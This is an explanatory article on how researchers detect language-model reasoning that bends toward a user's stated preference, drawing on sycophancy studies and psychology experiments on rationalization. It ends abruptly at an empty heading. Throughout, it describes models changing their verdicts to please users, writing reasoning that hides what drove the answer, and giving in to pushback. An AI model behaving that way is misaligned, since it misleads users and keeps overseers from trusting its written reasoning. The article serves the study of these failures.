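# Detecting AI reasoning that works backward from the conclusion the user wants

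## What does it mean to reason backward from the conclusion a user wants?

Many current language models, which are programs that write text, write out some reasoning before they give an answer. The answer doesn't always follow from that reasoning, though readers naturally assume it does. Sometimes the user has revealed which answer they would like, and that preference fixes the conclusion or tilts the reasoning toward it. The model then writes reasoning that supports the preferred answer. Research on this problem draws on two older subjects, sycophancy and rationalization. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user more than the evidence warrants. Rationalization, which psychologists and philosophers studied in people long before there were language models to test, is offering reasons for a conclusion reached on other grounds as if those reasons had produced it.

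In a hypothetical example, three people give the same model the same study of a four-day work week and ask whether it is any good. The study followed 140 employees at three companies for six months, without a control group, and found that output held steady while burnout fell. One person mentions supporting a four-day week, one mentions opposing it, and one gives no opinion. In its reply to the supporter, the model rates 140 employees an adequate sample for a workplace trial and the study persuasive. The opponent gets a reply that the study is weak because 140 employees is too small a sample for any general conclusion. The neutral user gets an assessment between the two.

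A careful reviewer could defend either remark about the sample, because a group of 140 may well be enough to detect a large fall in burnout and still reveal little about the wider economy. Someone who sees only one of the replies therefore has nothing obvious to object to. Comparing the replies exposes the problem, because the standard of criticism changed while the study stayed the same. In a stance-swap test, the tester makes this comparison by asking the same question several times and changing only the opinion the user expresses. In a related design, the tester adds a hint, meaning text that points to one answer, such as "I think it is B".

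If the replies differ by more than chance variation, the stated opinion had an effect. The difference alone doesn't show why the conclusion changed, when the model settled on it, or whether the influence appears in the written reasoning. Much confusion in the field comes from treating these questions as one.

### From prompt to answer

A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes this way before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes that it needs the third side, works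 out 13 cm by the Pythagorean theorem, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. Each step becomes input to the next, so the model can use the 13 it wrote when it adds the lengths.

Nothing in the procedure forces the answer to depend on the reasoning, though. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, writes the process as a product of two probabilities:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z, x)

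Here z is the prompt, x the chain of thought and y the answer. The model writes the chain of thought given the prompt, then the answer given both. The user's remark about favouring a four-day week is therefore still part of the input when the model gives its verdict on the study. The remark can affect the verdict directly, or through the reasoning by changing which points the model writes down.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, index activations by layer and by position in the chain of thought, where position zero is just before the first word of reasoning. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from these numbers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of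 Thought*, use a simple probe on yes-or-no questions. They record the activations at the last token before the reasoning, average them separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new case by how closely its activations align with that direction. In the four-day-week example, we could use a probe to try to predict whether the reply will call the sample adequate before the model has written anything about samples.

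Researchers usually measure a detector like this by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Even a probe with a high AUC may detect information that plays no part in producing the answer. To test for this, researchers can steer the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it writes, then check whether the output changes.

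### Why did the conclusion move?

The standard description of sycophancy centres on the user's approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines the general tendency as excessive accommodation of the user's perceived preferences or beliefs, and keeps the term "factual sycophancy" for cases where a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognize as false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) lists several forms of accommodation, including simply agreeing with a claim, building on a flawed premise without examining it, and offering praise or reassurance that distorts the user's understanding. The four-day-week case fits the general definition more easily than the factual one, because there is no reference answer for what counts as "an adequate sample".

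Shapira and colleagues object that approval gets too much of the blame. Users also provide information, and it is sensible to revise a judgment when they provide something new. Suppose the opponent had written, "I ran a trial like this at my own company and most of the staff worked on Fridays anyway." This is only an anecdote, but it raises a fair doubt about what the study measured. "I have never liked the idea" provides almost no evidence. On this account, a model can go wrong by giving the bare opinion as much weight as the anecdote deserves, even without any tendency to please the user. A revision should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer later proves true, since good evidence sometimes points the wrong way and an unsupported hunch is sometimes right.

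A central difficulty in studying sycophancy, according to *BASIL* (2025), is telling it apart from updating on evidence. The paper proposes a probabilistic method for doing so. The remark about sample size helps a little. A user's dislike of the four-day week might count as weak evidence about the policy, but it has almost no bearing on whether 140 people are enough to detect a fall in burnout. If the AI's judgment of the sample size also shifts with the user's view, updating on evidence is a less plausible explanation.

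The explanation most people have in mind is accommodation. The model changes its answer because of who will read it, and would have answered the same claim in the same prompt differently if there were nobody to accommodate. This doesn't require the model to have feelings, since training can reward agreement if people rate agreeable replies more highly.

The model may also have innocently interpreted the message as a request for arguments on the user's side. Developers want their models to meet such requests. In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out intended model behaviour, the assistant writes a case for limiting buildings to three storeys when a user asks for one (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic, in its published guidance for its model Claude, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. Under this distinction, a persuasive essay written on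 request is not a lie, because both parties know that it does not express the writer's own view.

The four-day-week users lack that shared knowledge. They asked for an assessment, and the same Model Spec's passage on sycophancy says the factual parts of a reply "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update clarifying, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises.) Real messages are often less clear than these. "I'm writing a column in favour of the four-day week, what do you make of this study?" could be a request for help making the case or for a warning about the study's weaknesses.

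### When did the conclusion settle?

In forward reasoning, the model starts writing without a fixed conclusion and reaches one by working through the material, as in the triangle example. A model reasoning forward about the study would weigh the size of the reported effect against the sample of 140 employees, notice the missing control group, and draw whatever conclusion those points support, regardless of who asked.

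In answer-first reasoning, which many papers call post-hoc reasoning, the model has already settled on an answer when it writes its reasons. Cox and colleagues speak of a "pre-committed answer" and limit the term to answers determined before the chain of thought begins. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition, in which the model reaches its answer "before, or early on in" the chain and works backward from it in the rest. The supporter's reply would be answer-first if the model had already settled on the favourable verdict by the last word of the prompt and added the sentence about an adequate sample later to justify it.

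In nudged reasoning, the model hasn't settled on a verdict when it starts. The term comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a chain of thought as a series of small decisions, such as which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to go back and check. A hint can slightly bias each decision. When answering the supporter, the model might recall that many workplace trials are smaller than this one, describe six months as a long follow-up, and say nothing about the control group. The favourable verdict then follows quite naturally from the earlier steps. How common this is compared with answer-first reasoning is an empirical question.

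Reasoning can also turn toward the user's answer in a single sentence. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks which geological events occur at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The correct option is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation after mentioning that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village. The model's reasoning favours the correct option for several sentences, then mentions the village in the fifth and leans toward the user's suggestion.

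A model can also be sycophantic without reasoning backward. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) describes an exchange in which a user asks where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, then follows up with "Are you sure?" The model works through the options again and correctly concludes that the tissue lies between two folds at the back of the mouth, but its reply gives a different option, "at all three sites". Li and colleagues sort replies by whether the reasoning reaches the right answer and whether the final answer is right, and they call good reasoning with a wrong answer "unfaithful capitulation". The reasoning in this example isn't backward, because it supports the answer that the model dropped.

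One written chain isn't enough to tell which of these happened, because the same prompt could have produced many others. Macar and colleagues therefore use resampling. They cut the reasoning at some point, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often each answer comes out. If 95 of 100 continuations call the sample adequate when the cut comes before any reasoning, it is natural to suspect answer-first reasoning. If the share instead rises gradually as more sentences are kept, nudging seems more likely.

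There is a gap in that inference. A competent model will put the triangle's perimeter at 30 cm in nearly every run even if it needs the written steps to get there, so an answer can be predictable without being settled. Liu and colleagues get at this by taking the reasoning away. Their "necessity" score compares the probability of the answer after the reasoning, p₁, with its probability when the prompt tells the model not to reason, p₀:

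necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is zero, and the model did not need the reasoning to reach its answer. If p₀ falls to 0.01, the score rises to about 0.96. Answer-first reasoning should produce a low score, but a low score does not prove that the reasoning was answer-first, since a model that can answer without reasoning may still have relied on its reasoning this time.

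### Does the influence appear in the text?

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so if replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, that step didn't contribute to it. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, not on some ulterior factor. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause. It should also be sound by ordinary standards such as logic, although they are inconsistent about this condition, calling it "not a strict requirement" and then counting it among conditions that are jointly necessary. To show how dependence can fail, they add a false line to the triangle prompt, stating that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model might copy the 32 into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the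 figure came from.

Other papers define faithfulness by how the influence reaches the answer. *CASE* counts a decision as faithful if the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise requires a path from prompt to reasoning to answer, with no shortcut from prompt to answer. Whether nudged reasoning counts as faithful depends on the definition. If the supporter's opinion tilts the reasoning and the tilted reasoning then produces the verdict, the decision passes the test in *CASE*, because the influence has gone entirely through the chain. It fails on completeness, because a reader of the chain would not learn that the opinion mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that faithfulness has several valid definitions and that different measures of it can disagree on the same data.

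Many reasoning models write a thinking section and then a separate reply. The thinking can mention a hint that the reply leaves out, and that mention doesn't help a user who sees only the reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference between the two texts.

### How the answers combine

Knowing the answer to one of the three questions does little to settle the other two. Suppose the supporter writes, "After twenty years in personnel management I'm sure the four-day week works." A model might give that remark far too much weight as evidence, reach a favourable verdict before writing anything, and then produce a chain of thought that cites the adequate sample and never mentions the twenty years. This reasoning is answer-first and omits its cause, even though nothing in it involves pleasing the user. In another run, the model might drift toward agreement step by step,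 for the sake of agreement, and write, "The user is keen on this, so I'll lead with the strengths." In that case the influence is accommodation, and the chain of thought discloses it.

A model can also rationalize a true conclusion. If the study really is good, the supporter gets a correct verdict backed by accurate reasons, but their preference may still have determined the verdict. Answer-first reasoning doesn't require a preference, either. Cox and colleagues argue that it can be efficient, because a model that is already highly confident in an answer gains little by deriving it again. The harm comes when the early answer is wrong, and they distinguish two forms of it. In confabulation, the model invents a premise, such as telling the supporter that the study had a control group when it had none. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, as when a reply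 lists the study's real weaknesses and then calls it solid. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns against treating post-hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness as directly linked.

"Motivated reasoning" ordinarily means reasoning biased toward a desired conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin introduce it as rationalizing a predetermined answer, but they apply the label more broadly. They run each question with and without a hint. A response counts as "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted answer, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer despite the hint, and "aligned" if it gives the hinted answer either way. A response that drifts gradually toward the hint therefore gets the same label as one whose answer was fixed in advance.

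Different tests bear on different questions, and each has a blind spot.

| Test | Question it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the user's stated stance | Did the conclusion move at all? | Why it moved, and when it settled |
| Change who makes the claim, how well supported it is, or who will read the answer | Why did it move? | When it settled |
| Resample from points along the reasoning, or remove the reasoning | When did it settle? | Why it moved; a predictable answer may not be a settled one |
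| Probe the activations, then steer them | When did it settle? | Why it moved, unless the design also varies the reason |
| Read the thinking section and the reply for any mention of the stance | Does the influence appear in the text? | Whether a stance that the text mentions made any difference |

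## How do psychologists show that people's reasons came after their conclusions?

People can usually give sensible-sounding reasons for a judgment, but those reasons may have come after it. To find out, psychologists change something that people overlook or consider irrelevant, then compare its effect on their judgments with what they say about it.

The definition of rationalization determines what an experiment needs to show. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2017), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis say a person rationalizes when something with little bearing on whether a view is justified, such as self-interest, leads them to favour the view and then biases how they search for and assess reasons. For example, a manager who wants Fridays off might favour the four-day-week study for that reason, then dwell on its strengths and skim past the missing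 control group. The manager is rationalizing, even if sincere. A researcher who accepts the study after reading it carefully, and only later collects more arguments for a debate, isn't rationalizing, although those arguments also came after the conclusion.

Besides showing that the reasons came after the conclusion, an experiment would therefore have to show that something irrelevant produced the conclusion and then shaped the reasons. Each available method shows part of this.

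### Hidden causes

The simplest method is to find something that demonstrably affects people's choices and see whether they mention it. In the best-known example, from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the one on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers raised it directly, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident. They had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.)

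In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was supposed to make students more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, yet they almost never gave a pair as the reason for their answer. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

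Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a response of that kind. People might cite a stocking's weave rather than its place on the table because only the weave seems a plausible reason for liking it. On this account, people will be right when the real cause happens to be plausible, but they should do no better than observers who have only read a description of the experiment. In the comparisons Nisbett and Wilson report, the observers' guesses closely resembled the participants' mistaken explanations.

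They also describe an older experiment which suggests that even a correct explanation can be a guess. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier would casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. But Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any role.

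These experiments don't establish that people's reasons came after their conclusions. The shoppers explained their choices afterward because that is when the interviewers asked. Their explanations left out something that had made a difference, but they may still have had reasons while choosing. A shopper might have compared the weave of each pair in turn, found each slightly better than the last, and chosen the rightmost pair through reasoning that its position had influenced. Nisbett and Wilson concede that position may have been only one of the causes, so the shoppers may have been correct that something else mattered more. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly, and that, because the questions came seconds or minutes later, the results don't rule out accurate reports from people alerted beforehand.

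*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concluded that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own data don't hold up after accounting for demand characteristics, the cues that reveal to participants what an experimenter expects. It also objected to their comparison of participants with observers, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A match therefore doesn't prove that the participant was guessing.

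K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports, and *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats their disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarized the subject became. Much of Ericsson and Simon's case depends on when people speak. People who think aloud during a task report what they currently have in mind, while people who explain themselves afterwards must rely on memory and inference. A model also writes its chain of thought during the task, which may be part of why readers trust it. Experiments test whether that trust is justified by adding a hint to a model's prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, which is the same logic as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment.

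### Switched choices

A hidden cause can show that an explanation is incomplete. To show that a particular reason came after a choice, researchers at Lund University in Sweden used a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

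People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but even with dissimilar faces they caught no more than 27% of switches at the time. Of the participants who missed every switch, 84% believed they would have noticed one.

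Most people therefore explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blond woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Such a reason can't have led to the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted the face they had really picked, such as a smile, even though the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in emotional engagement, detail or confidence between explanations of switched choices and those of real ones.

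Earlier experiments had shown only across a whole group that people's stated reasons differed from the causes of their choices. Johansson and colleagues point out that the card trick can show that one person's stated reason was invented. They also raise the possibility that people may invent reasons for their ordinary choices, because explanations for switched and unswitched choices look so alike, but they don't endorse it. That conclusion would need more evidence, since true and invented explanations could easily get the same ratings for detail and confidence. The experiment also didn't involve a motive, because nobody had anything to gain from preferring the other face. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the mechanism, and they expect that most people would have spotted the switches if told to look for them.

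The same laboratory found similar results in *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and others, 2010), where shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then sampled their choice again after the experimenters had secretly swapped the contents of the containers. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) say that the effect has been replicated in a variety of domains, and that people can come to like the rejected option more within seconds of being led to believe they chose it.

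*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, which people might be expected to keep track of better than a preference between two jams. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated abstract principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned over the first page on the clipboard, a lightly glued strip of paper came away from it, revealing the same statements with two of them reversed. "Forbidden" might now read "permitted" beside an unchanged rating. The researchers then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them.

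Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged which side each explanation supported. Counting only the explanations on which all three agreed, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of the view they had just recorded. People were more likely to catch a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed about 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale.

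The procedure may have encouraged some people to go along with the apparent answer. After each statement, the experimenter summed up that answer in a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", which takes a little nerve to contradict. But Hall and colleagues told people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and ticking the wrong box on a form is an easy mistake to admit. Politeness also doesn't explain very well why so many people argued well enough that blind raters placed them on the opposite side.

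A researcher can run a similar test on a language model by inserting an answer the model never gave into the text of a conversation and asking for the reasons behind it. If the model supplies them, it can justify a conclusion it was handed. The test doesn't show whether the model's ordinary reasoning works that way, and the same limit applies to the people in the park.

### Swapped details

People often defend a moral verdict by appealing to a principle, which is supposed to apply no matter who is involved. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested whether people apply principles that consistently, using dilemmas that set consequentialism against deontology. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, so killing one person to save many can be right. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong regardless of the good they do.

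In the first experiment, 88 students read about someone who pushes a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half the students, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the rest, the man was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names were meant to suggest race, which the story never mentioned. Students then rated whether the act was justified and moral, and how far they agreed with general statements, for example that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberal students were more favourable to sacrificing one person to save many when the victim was Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference.

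That design changed both the victim and the people he died to save. A second experiment, with 176 students and members of the public, changed only the name of an injured man thrown from an overcrowded lifeboat, and the result was the same. Of the members of the public, 92% said they would not have answered differently had the man been of another race.

Conservatives showed the bias too. In another experiment, 144 students read about a military attack that foreseeably killed innocent civilians. Conservatives accepted the deaths more readily when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi forces killed Americans. This time, liberals showed no reliable difference.

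Uhlmann and colleagues also tested whether these people held a general principle at all, or openly believed that different cases call for different rules. They gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other. The students judged the two almost identically (the correlation was 0.98), and all of them said that race should play no part. Among liberals, the verdict on both stories depended on which name came first. Those who began with Tyrone tended to reject the sacrifice, and then rejected it for Chip as well to be consistent. A model that can see its earlier answer might also stick to it, which is a good reason to put the versions of a stance-swap test to it in separate conversations.

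In four of the five experiments, the key result had a p-value between .03 and .05, which means that if the swapped detail had no real effect, chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong 3 to 5 times in 100. A run of results this close to the conventional cutoff of .05 is weaker support than the number of experiments suggests. The analysis of the 38 students also appears to count their two nearly identical sets of answers as 76 separate observations, which would make the effect of order look more certain than it was.

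The experiments don't show whether the verdict came before the principle, because Uhlmann and colleagues averaged people's verdicts and their agreement with the general statements into a single score. The researchers favour the interpretation that the name produced a verdict, which people then defended with whatever principle suited it. But the name might instead have made one principle feel more compelling, which then led to the verdict. Either way, a detail that people themselves called irrelevant changed the outcome.

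*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on hiring and college admissions. In one, men chose between a male and a female applicant for a job with a construction company. One applicant had more education and the other had more experience. Participants tended to choose the man whichever advantage he had, and they gave education more importance when he had more of it than when the woman did. Norton and colleagues call this casuistry, and argue that it lets people favour a group while appearing unbiased, even to themselves.

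Education and experience are both legitimate reasons to hire someone, so, as with the remarks about 140 employees, we can see the bias only by comparing several decisions. A standard that changes with the preferred result is good evidence of rationalization in the group as a whole. But each participant saw only one version, so we can't tell which of them would have hired the man anyway.

The pattern doesn't show the motive either. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2020) sets out four competing theories of how people choose between male and female candidates. People may be engaging in motivated discrimination, applying expectations about what men and women are like, acting on liberal ideals, or responding to their guess about the study's purpose.

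### Removed reasons

If a conclusion rests on reasons, refuting those reasons should weaken it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tested this with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in interviews they described in an unpublished 2000 manuscript. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody, and feel closer afterwards. Most people said that this was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of a child with a genetic disorder or of emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story had ruled it out. Many people dropped one reason after another but didn't change their verdict, sometimes admitting that they couldn't explain it but simply knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

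Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people reason afterwards, mostly to justify the judgment to others. A central piece of evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep their verdict even after every reason they offered for it has failed. This seems to show directly that the verdict came before the reasons.

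Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They asked people whether they believed the story, and many doubted that the siblings could be so sure of avoiding harm, even after an interviewer had assured them of it. Someone who thinks an act is likely to hurt the people involved has a good reason to condemn it, even after they stop arguing the point. Others thought it was wrong to break a widely shared rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Once Royzman and colleagues set aside people with such reasons, almost nobody was left who counted as dumbfounded.

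In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), Cillian McHugh and colleagues again found people who kept their verdict while admitting they had no reason for it. But the objection of Royzman and colleagues applies to any test of this type. Rebutting a person's stated reasons removes only those reasons, and only if the person accepts the rebuttal. A verdict that survives could rest on an intuition, on a reason the person never put into words, or on a justified suspicion that the story is too neat. Similar doubts apply when a language model keeps its answer after a user has rebutted its reasons.

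Hall and colleagues note that the results of their reversed survey fit Haidt's idea that people construct moral arguments after the fact, but fit less well with his idea that an intuition settles the verdict first. If people had strong gut feelings about email surveillance, the reversed statement should have felt wrong to them, and for many it didn't. Hall and colleagues take this to mean that argument, whether or not it comes afterwards, plays a larger part in moral judgment than theories based on feeling allow. At least some participants may have had no firm conclusion for their reasons to follow.

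### Limits on wishful conclusions

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argues that people can't believe just anything they like. She distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion, whatever it may be, from a directional goal of reaching a particular one. People with a directional goal still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. But the goal biases which memories they recall and which rules of inference they apply. Because they don't notice this, they believe they have been objective.

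Kunda's evidence includes experiments in which some students heard that introverts tend to be more successful, while others heard that extraverts do. Mostly outgoing students rated themselves as less extraverted after hearing that introversion was desirable, but they still rated themselves as extraverts. They could recall enough introverted behavior to shift their self-image a little, but too much outgoing behavior to reverse it.

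Her account makes it harder to divide reasons into those that come before a conclusion and those that come after it. A person may want a conclusion from the start, search for support in a biased way, and give it up if the search fails. Their belief still depends on the reasons, even though the wish came first. This suggests that a manager who wants Fridays off could talk themselves into trusting a four-day-week trial with 140 employees, but would have much more trouble trusting a trial with three.

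In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed one way the search for reasons becomes biased. In two of the three experiments, people dipped a paper strip in their saliva to test for an enzyme deficiency. The enzyme was fictitious, and the strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. The experimenters told some people that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept the result as final and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more things in their recent lives that could have affected the test, and rated it as less accurate.

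Raising a sound reason only when the result is unwelcome is a different fault from inventing one. An irregular night's sleep might really affect a medical test, but the people with good news had slept badly too and had no incentive to mention it. A reply made up entirely of sound criticisms can be biased in the same way, if the writer would have left them out had the result been welcome. Double-checking isn't always a bias. Bad news about one's health may justify a second test when good news doesn't, and it may conflict with what a person had good grounds to expect. But that doesn't obviously justify rating the same test as less accurate.

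### Can rationalizing be useful?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that rationalization has a useful function. In his definition, a person does something, then works out which beliefs and desires would have made it reasonable, and often adopts them. The person treats the action as reasoned, when it may have come from habit, instinct or a social norm. But habits, instincts and norms tend to contain information. Suppose someone always avoids a certain street without having thought about it, and when asked says that it must be dangerous. This wasn't their reason, but it may well be true, because the habit may have formed after a few bad experiences there. Once they have put the belief into words, they can use it in planning or warn a friend.

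On this view, the benefit depends on whether the behaviour contained any information, which it often does in ordinary life but not in a card trick. Someone who explains why they preferred a face they had rejected, and then grows to like it more, has learned something false about themselves through a process that might help them elsewhere.

The journal published Cushman's article with commentaries, several of which accept that rationalization can be useful but reject his account of why. In *Rationalization in the Pejorative Sense* (2020), Ellis and Schwitzgebel argue that he chose the wrong central case. They say the typical rationalizer is defending a conclusion they favour for bad reasons, and may not have acted yet. Cushman's explanation therefore covers less than he intends, and it obscures the harm that rationalizing can do. The manager who wants Fridays off is an example, because wanting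 a shorter week is not evidence of the study's quality.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, in *Rationalization Is Irrational and Self-Serving, but Useful* (2020), objects to the claim about function. He argues that when people change their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of having acted badly or foolishly, they are protecting their self-image, which helps them stay motivated, rather than extracting true beliefs from their behaviour. Neil Levy, in *Rationalization Enables Cooperation and Cultural Evolution* (2020), doubts that people usually need to attribute reasons to themselves to plan, and thinks that doing so can sometimes be harmful. He suggests that it mainly benefits other people, who can cooperate more easily with someone who gives reasons for their behaviour, and learn more from them.

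## Do people reason toward what their audience wants to hear?

A language model that sides with a user is following someone else's preference, unlike a manager who wants Fridays off and so has a personal stake in the four-day week. The closest human parallel is a person who must explain an opinion to a listener whose views they already know. Psychologists have found that people in this position often shift toward the listener's view. It has been harder to explain why, because they may want to be agreeable, may be treating the listener's opinion as evidence, or both.

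### Known and unknown audiences

Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarizes a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on how people think when they expect to justify their views to someone. Those who knew that the person was liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who didn't know the person's views kept their positions but thought in more complex ways. Tetlock called this more complex thinking preemptive self-criticism, because they seemed to be preparing for whatever objections might come up.

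People who change what they say to suit an audience may just be showing tact. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt their audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. He said people sometimes do this deliberately and sometimes without noticing.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested whether people's thinking changes too. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, they asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected to stay anonymous. The rest expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some people privately wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a form that the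 partner would see. Others marked the form first.

| Partner | Opinion (thoughts listed first) | Opinion (form marked first) | Complexity (thoughts listed first) | Complexity (form marked first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Both scales run from 1 to 7, and a higher opinion score means a more liberal view. A complexity score of 1 means the person saw only one side of the issue, and a 3 means they recognized competing considerations without connecting them. Even the group with the most complex reasoning scored only 2.05, so its reasoning was not especially subtle.

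People who listed their thoughts before marking the form shifted toward their partner's views, both on the form and in the thoughts they had written in confidence. Those expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue, while those expecting a conservative partner listed 1.49 and 0.93. People who marked the form first hardly shifted, although they also knew their partner's views.

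Tetlock and colleagues had predicted a quick, almost automatic shift that wouldn't depend on the order of the tasks. If people had decided to agree as soon as they learned who the partner was, those who marked the form first should have shifted too. The researchers concluded that people had tried to see each issue as the partner would, and that this changed their opinions. This process is closer to nudged reasoning than to answer-first reasoning. The written thoughts may not fully explain the shift, though, because adjusting for them statistically reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

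Thinking served a different purpose once people had taken a position. Among those who had already marked the form, people who expected a conversation listed simpler thoughts than anonymous people did, whatever the partner's politics. They were apparently collecting reasons why they were right. Anonymous people who had marked the form showed no such simplification, so taking a position simplified people's thoughts only when they also expected to defend it.

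Hiding the audience's opinion does not reliably improve judgment. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that people who expected to justify their predictions were more likely to moderate them in response to irrelevant details. Someone preparing for every possible objection may give weight to details that don't matter.

### The wish to get along

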